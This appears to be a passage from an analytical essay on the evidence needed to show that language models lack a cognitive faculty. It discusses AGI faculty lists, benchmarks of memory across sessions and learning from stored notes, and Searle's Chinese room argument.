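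Passing the test is also evidence, against the claim that the faculty is absent. With the format fixed, a model without the faculty passes 5% of the time and a model with it passes 90% of the time, so a pass lowers the probability of absence from 50% to about 5%. If the answers had leaked into the training data and a model without the faculty could pass half the time, a pass would lower that probability only to 36%.

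Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for a real test, but researchers can estimate some of them. If a model gets 60% of the matched control questions wrong, for example, a critic can't assume that having the faculty would be enough to pass the test. Writing down the ratio also helps a critic and a defender see which of the two probabilities they disagree about.

### Evidence for and against absence

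Several kinds of evidence would support the claim that a faculty is absent, and each leaves something open:

| Evidence of absence | What it cannot show |
|---|---|
| The model fails varied tasks that share only the faculty | That the tasks really have no other demand in common |
| It succeeds on matched controls | That the controls cover every other demand of the test |
| It still fails after researchers remove auxiliary factors | That no unknown factor remains |
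| Later generations of models fail too | That a new training method would not help |
| Researchers can explain the failure from the model's design or internal activity | That the explanation applies to other designs, or to a system with tools |

Tests of a specific faculty need controls, because a model's failure on every task is little evidence about any one faculty. GestaltBench, for example, used ordinary animal photographs as a control, which made it unlikely that models missed the hidden animals simply because they did not know those animals.

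An explanation of why a model fails is the critic's best reason to expect similar failures, but the explanation may hold only under certain conditions. For example, the proofs that a transformer cannot solve certain problems in a single pass do not apply to a model that writes out its reasoning.

The evidence against absence also has limits:

| Evidence of presence | What it cannot show |
|---|---|
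| The model succeeds on new items | That it isn't using a shortcut that works on those items too |
| Its answers change exactly when they should | That it can handle kinds of change nobody tested |
| Researchers find an internal mechanism and show that it produces the answers | That the mechanism covers everything the faculty does in people |

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reviews research on grammar that provides all three kinds of evidence. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will get this wrong, because "cabinet" is singular. Modern models do well on many tests like this. To rule out a subtler shortcut, researchers trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were adjacent. The models still got agreement right in new sentences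 where many words separated the two.

Other researchers examined the internal activity of a model and erased the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The model got worse at subject-verb agreement, so it had been using that information. Finding the information alone would not have been enough, because a model may never use it. The result is strong evidence that models can learn this part of grammar. It does not show that they learn it as children do, since they read far more words than any child hears.

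A mechanism may also be narrower than the faculty. For instance, the attention heads that Qwen used for false beliefs only had to choose between an old location and a current one.

### Two lists of faculties to test

Most claims that language models lack a faculty start with whichever faculty the critic has in mind. Two groups have instead drawn up lists meant to cover all of human thinking, and either list could be used to plan a series of tests.

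*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. It treats the last two as combinations of the other eight.

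One protocol has three stages. Researchers first give a system many tasks that test each faculty. The tasks should be private, independently audited, and varied in format and difficulty. The researchers then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same instructions and with the same tools. Finally, they calculate what share of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of its strengths and weaknesses.

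This would be much better than comparing a model with a guess about what people can do. However, Burnell and colleagues present profiles only for hypothetical systems, because many of the tests did not exist yet. In a blog post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) said that the gaps were largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests. The protocol also measures what a system can do, not how it does it, so a low score would show where a system is weak but not why.

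The other list does come with scores. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on human test scores. Each ability is worth ten percentage points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
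|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean it was 57% as intelligent as a person, because many points depend on reaching a threshold. On one test of inductive reasoning, a model that does worse than the average person gets no points, and one that beats 90% of people gets full marks. The equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, because a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store any new memories.

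The scores are also old. As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still had figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Are human faculties the right units?

Both groups started from research on people but divided the mind differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count theory of mind and planning as small parts of reasoning, worth two points and one point respectively. Burnell and colleagues put social cognition, which includes theory of mind, at the same level as reasoning, and place planning under executive functions. Speed is one of the ten abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 list, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out, partly because it depends on hardware.

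These units may not suit machines. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups abilities largely by which scores rise and fall together across people, and models may differ from one another in other ways. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines and that machines will have abilities people lack. They already had to add one such ability, the direct perception of text, because a language model receives tokens without having to see or hear them.

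If a human faculty also works as a single faculty in models, models that do well on one of its tasks should tend to do well on the others. Training on some of the tasks should improve performance on the rest, and disrupting the internal mechanism behind one task should harm performance on the others. The first prediction failed in GestaltBench, where models' rankings barely agreed across its 12 families of pictures.

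A list of human faculties still helps ensure that tests don't omit a whole class of tasks. If a system can't do something that nearly all adults can, employers and users will want to know, whatever the cause. But showing that the system fails because it lacks one faculty requires more evidence.

### The claim that language models lack long-term memory

The score of zero for long-term memory storage is a good case for applying this standard because the claim behind it comes with an explanation. Developers normally fix a model's weights (its parameters) before release, and using the model does not change them. Critics conclude that a language model has no long-term memory and cannot learn on the job as a person does.

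The claim that the network alone retains nothing between sessions is true by design and needs no experiment. Its weights stay fixed, so it begins each session in the same state. Fixing them is a practical choice, and *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the reasons: training is expensive, new training can overwrite old knowledge, and every update requires fresh safety tests.

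The claim that a model can't remember is more interesting if it is about the whole system, including a harness that can store notes from one session and let the model read them in another. Someone who says such a system still can't remember is predicting that, in a new session, it will do no better than a fresh copy of itself, even on tasks where its earlier experience would help.

### Do stored notes count?

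Hendrycks and colleagues tested memory in a new session with external tools switched off. In one example test, the examiner introduces the model to several fictional people and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, asks which one is the botanist. In others, the model must recognise a voice or use a cipher it learned days earlier.

"A Definition of AGI" doesn't say whether a product's own stored notes count as an external tool, but it clearly doesn't regard looking things up as real memory. It calls long contexts and document retrieval "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness. It argues that long contexts take a lot of computation and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, and it favors something like a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

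Ordinary usage partly supports them. If a man with severe amnesia keeps a diary, we say that the diary makes up for his lost memory, not that he has regained it. But a diary can be good enough for many purposes, and the question is which ones. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that everything a current system retains is outside its weights, then compares the problem to flight, where engineers built aeroplanes without working out how to flap wings.

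Burnell and colleagues ask only how well a machine keeps track of information over time, regardless of how it stores memories. They also want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they recognize that if a system can search the internet for a historical date, the test no longer measures what it remembers about history.

If a memory test forbids stored notes, a system with fixed weights will fail it whether or not it could have remembered with notes. The probability of failure is close to 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is also close to 1, and the failure is no evidence about what the system can do with notes. It is good evidence only that the system can't remember without them, which was already known from its design.

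A system that keeps notes might still behave differently from one whose weights change. It has to realise that it should look something up, and it may have thousands of notes to search. Some skills are also hard to write down, such as telling a good experiment from a bad one. Critics who think notes can't substitute for changing weights should predict that systems relying on notes will fail in these ways.

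### A fair test of memory

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) gives a system tasks it can improve at only by learning from earlier attempts. In one, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels. It isn't told that prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the benchmark renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

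They run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. The difference shows how much the experience helped. They then divide it by the room for improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If a hypothetical system scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it, its gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25%. This measure doesn't count what a strong model could already do.

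All 12 systems in the main comparison gained something. The best result, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in the context. The researchers also tried five combinations of a model with a dedicated memory system. Three gained less than the same model with plain history, including the most expensive, which gained 8.6%. One gained about the same, and one slightly more (9.4% against 6.2%). Systems often failed to correct early mistakes despite feedback.

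These results refute the idea that a model with fixed weights can't learn from experience at all. But a history that fits in the context is closer to working memory than to long-term memory, so a fair test also needs a new session.

### What happened across sessions

Tablan and colleagues tested memory across separate sessions. A model played a bank's customer service agent in 97 tasks, four times each. After every conversation, it wrote a short rule in a shared store that it could search in later conversations. Compared with having no memory, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it was also shown the right actions after a failure. With these corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory.

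The result shows that information from one session can improve performance in another. But the tasks were identical each time, and a model that has seen the right actions can write them down. The result is therefore good evidence of retention but weak evidence of learning that carries over to new problems. The researchers also work for The Memory Company, whose memory system they were testing.

In a further experiment, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each did better with the other's notes than with none. A person can't borrow someone else's memories in this way, so a critic might say the models were just reading instructions. That fairly describes what the network does, but the system as a whole still kept what it had learned.

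Experience carries over less well to new problems. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five AI agents series of related machine-learning tasks, with 30 minutes per task. One version of each agent kept its files and conversation from task to task, and the other started each task afresh. On a 100-point scale, the versions with experience were 24 points ahead on average after a quarter of the time but only 1.2 points ahead at the end. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a clearly better final result with experience than without it.

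Experience mostly helped the agents get started. The best models may also have had little left to gain, because they did well without any memory. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Qin and colleagues also ran a good matched control. They started a new session for every task and gave the agent relevant notes from earlier tasks, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. If the relevant notes helped no more than the unrelated ones, any benefit would not have come from what the agent had learned. Relevant notes improved the first attempts of three models but slowed their later progress, while Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. Relevant notes did not reliably improve any model's final result. In one case, very specific notes kept Sonnet 4.6 using a weaker method.

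A system can score low on a memory benchmark for reasons other than poor memory. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and later levels build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels. But a system that fails one level also fails all the later levels of that task, and it may have failed the first because the work was hard rather than because it forgot something. Only testing the same system with and without its memory could separate these explanations.

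### Where the memory claim stands

If the claim means that language models can't retain anything between sessions, it is true of the bare network but false of systems that store notes. There is good support for the narrower claim that, in 2026, systems with fixed weights often make poor use of what they have retained. They apply old lessons too widely, hold on to outdated beliefs, and get little help from it on new problems once they have had time to work.

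All four studies kept the weights fixed, so none could compare notes with weights that change or show that fixed weights caused the failures. The cause may instead be how a model chooses and uses its notes, which could improve without a change in design. The LessWrong post *When Memories Get Good* reports that newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant notes, and predicts that learning from notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. This is one user's impression, but researchers could test it by giving the same notes to successive models. As *SCLATE* (2026) stresses, models differ widely in how they use the same memory system, so a result for one combination of model and memory system may not hold for another.

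A better test of the critics' explanation would run for weeks and include skills that are hard to write down. Researchers would compare three versions of one system: one with no memory, one with notes, and one whose weights change as it works. People would do the same tasks and could also keep notes. If the version with notes stopped improving while the people and the version with changing weights kept getting better, the critics would have strong evidence that fixed weights are the problem. If the version with notes did as well as the one with changing weights, it would be hard to say what ability fixed weights take away.

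### Claims that no behaviour could refute

Some claims make no prediction that such a test could check, but René Descartes made one about performance. As Millière and Buckner recount, he held that no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, though even the dullest person can. Language models can do this in ordinary conversation, so his prediction was wrong there.

In his Chinese room argument of 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a closed room with a rulebook in English. Messages in Chinese come in under the door. The man finds each character by its shape, follows the rules, and sends back characters he can't read. The rules are so good that people outside believe they are writing to a native speaker, yet the man understands none of it. According to Searle, a computer running a program does nothing the man doesn't do, so running a program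 can't be enough for understanding.

Searle's Chinese room is a conceptual argument about what understanding is. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle's central premise is that a program only has rules for handling symbols, and that such rules can't give the symbols meaning. The best-known objection is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about the argument, but their disagreement doesn't depend on benchmark results.

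Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room answers as well as someone who understands Chinese. Every test result is then equally probable with or without real understanding, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. Test results therefore can't support or refute the argument.

Evidence about a machine's internal workings doesn't help test Searle's claim either, because his argument applies to any program. Ned Block's thought experiment describes a machine, later called Blockhead, that converses by looking up replies in a giant table of all possible conversations. Like Searle, Block meant to show that good conversation doesn't prove intelligence, but researchers can find out whether a particular machine works the way Blockhead does. Millière and Buckner point out that language models do not, since they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

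Searle may be right about understanding, but it doesn't follow that a model without real understanding will fail at law, medicine or mathematics. That conclusion also requires the premise that nobody can do such work without real understanding. Searle's Chinese room can't support this premise, because the man in the room does his work perfectly. Bender and Koller's octopus argument also concerns meaning, but they added such a premise, which gave their critics something to test.
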